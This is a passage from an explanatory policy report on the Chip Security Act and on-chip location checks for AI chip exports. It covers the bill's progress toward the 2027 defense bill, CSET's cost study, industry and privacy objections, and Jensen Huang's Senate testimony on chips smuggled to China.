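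The simpler methods seem quick to introduce. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes a range of checks that could be in place in about a year.

The Secretary could also waive the requirements for reasons such as an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The Secretary's reports would have to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with approved mechanisms. Supporters of on-chip checks have long wanted looser controls in exchange for such mechanisms.

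### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 5, 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense bill.

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Less than a week earlier, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the bill. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, the Senate still had only its Armed Services Committee's version.

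Support grew in November after Jensen Huang temporarily lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting exports. The article lists the Chip Security Act among at least four bills that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass.

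Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee oversees export controls, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills in the defense package and needed only Scott's approval. Two days later, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) still called the three measures only likely to pass by the end of the year.

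Faisal describes the Chip Security Act in the package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That fits the June text, which makes pings optional, but the final wording could still differ. The other two bills would restrict sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China and sales of equipment for making advanced chips, and neither bill depends on a check inside the chip.

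### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed study of location checks. The study concludes that these checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but have significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

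The study judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory management tools, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including GPS and estimates based on the networks the chip connects to. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

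The researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is good evidence that pings are more cost-effective, at least within the range of assumptions the researchers tried, but it does not show that pings would catch most smuggled chips. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up leads, because a ping can show that something has changed but cannot find a missing chip.

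The cost estimates cover different things. IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CBO estimated that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, to pay for ten additional BIS employees who would write rules, process applications and prepare reports. CBO's figure does not include what chip makers and data centers would spend on the checks.

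CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose. This approach resembles the June text, but CSET would accept only methods that met its four criteria, and inventory tools alone would not meet them.

The study also recommends making a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. AI chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and without a single responsible body, each company could assume that the next one was keeping track. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

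### Nvidia, the chip industry and the critics

Chip companies opposed the bill. Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, lengthened the bill's deadlines, but presents this as an assumption. The June text makes several concessions that would matter to the association's members. It rules out requiring hardware changes for location checks, exempts companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and has officials consider industry feedback at each stage.

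Technical feasibility seems to have been less of an obstacle. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Foster has an interest in saying so because he sponsors the bill, but Nvidia's location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, supports his account. The software began as an optional install for customers.

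Nvidia's software is no longer optional for cloud companies outside the United States, and Faisal reports that it can track processors for US government audits. In 2025, Nvidia's security chief defended such features as optional and under the user's control, which is now harder to say for these customers. But the software still only reports on a chip and cannot shut it off. Congress also seems to be heading toward compulsory check-ins without a shut-off.

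Critics also object to the check-in. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because companies install chips deep inside servers in complicated data centers. CSET's findings and Nvidia's software have weakened that objection, and a regulator looking for smugglers does not need to know where a chip is every second. The article's other objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, is stronger.

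Privacy is another concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, which are as weak here as they are for chip licenses. But the June text would give the government more information than that. It would let the Secretary record each exported chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the details. A foreign buyer who distrusts Washington might care about that record even if Washington could never shut off the chip.

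### Huang's testimony and the missing chips

The Senate hearing on December 3 showed why officials want such a record. Mollman reports that Huang "regretfully" acknowledged smuggling but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, writes that Huang blamed a global supply chain with many layers. In his prepared remarks, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced AI chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

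Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. According to McGuire, Huang could not or would not say. Huang told the committee that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for where his customers resold them. He thought he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025.

Huang's testimony is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since he had every reason to deny it, but it provides little information about the scale. A registry and regular pings could have given investigators much of what they lacked, including how many chips had reached each site and when some of them stopped responding.

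McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. If one body had known where each chip was supposed to be, as CSET recommends, it could have detected these resales as soon as the chips reported the wrong location.

But a location check might have missed much of what worried the senators. Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper, and McGuire reports that its first major customer commitment came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If a Chinese customer had rented Megaspeed's chips while they stayed in an approved data center in Southeast Asia, every location check would have come back normal. The government addressed such rentals separately on November 16, 2026, with a rule that bars China from renting large quantities of the AI chips it may not buy. The rule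 also requires an export license for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

### Leads for investigators, but no halt

Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. He thinks no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Leads from location reports could be valuable, because BIS now relies on tips, trade data, intelligence and occasional visits. In the Malaysian case, a weekly ping could have alerted officials within days of the chips leaving the data center. They could then have questioned the company, warned other sellers and blocked its next order, which would make it harder to use the same shell company twice. But BIS would have to investigate the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely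 constrained. Thousands of chips that stop reporting without explanation could overwhelm an agency that cannot investigate the cases it already has.

Meanwhile, the 2,400 chips would keep working in China, even if the location check worked perfectly. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 1.5×10²⁶ operations over five years, or one and a half training runs of the size that American rules once required developers to report. If they had needed 6.8-day licenses, with two in reserve, and the authorizer had refused to renew as soon as they disappeared, they could have done at most about 1.7 percent of one such run. That comparison assumes a license check that the smuggler could not defeat. Nobody has built one, whereas a location check is much closer to deployment.

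Location reporting has even less effect on a lawful owner's training run. A company could train a frontier model on 100,000 chips in an approved data center while every chip responded to its pings on time. If the data center were in the United States, the June text would not require any check.
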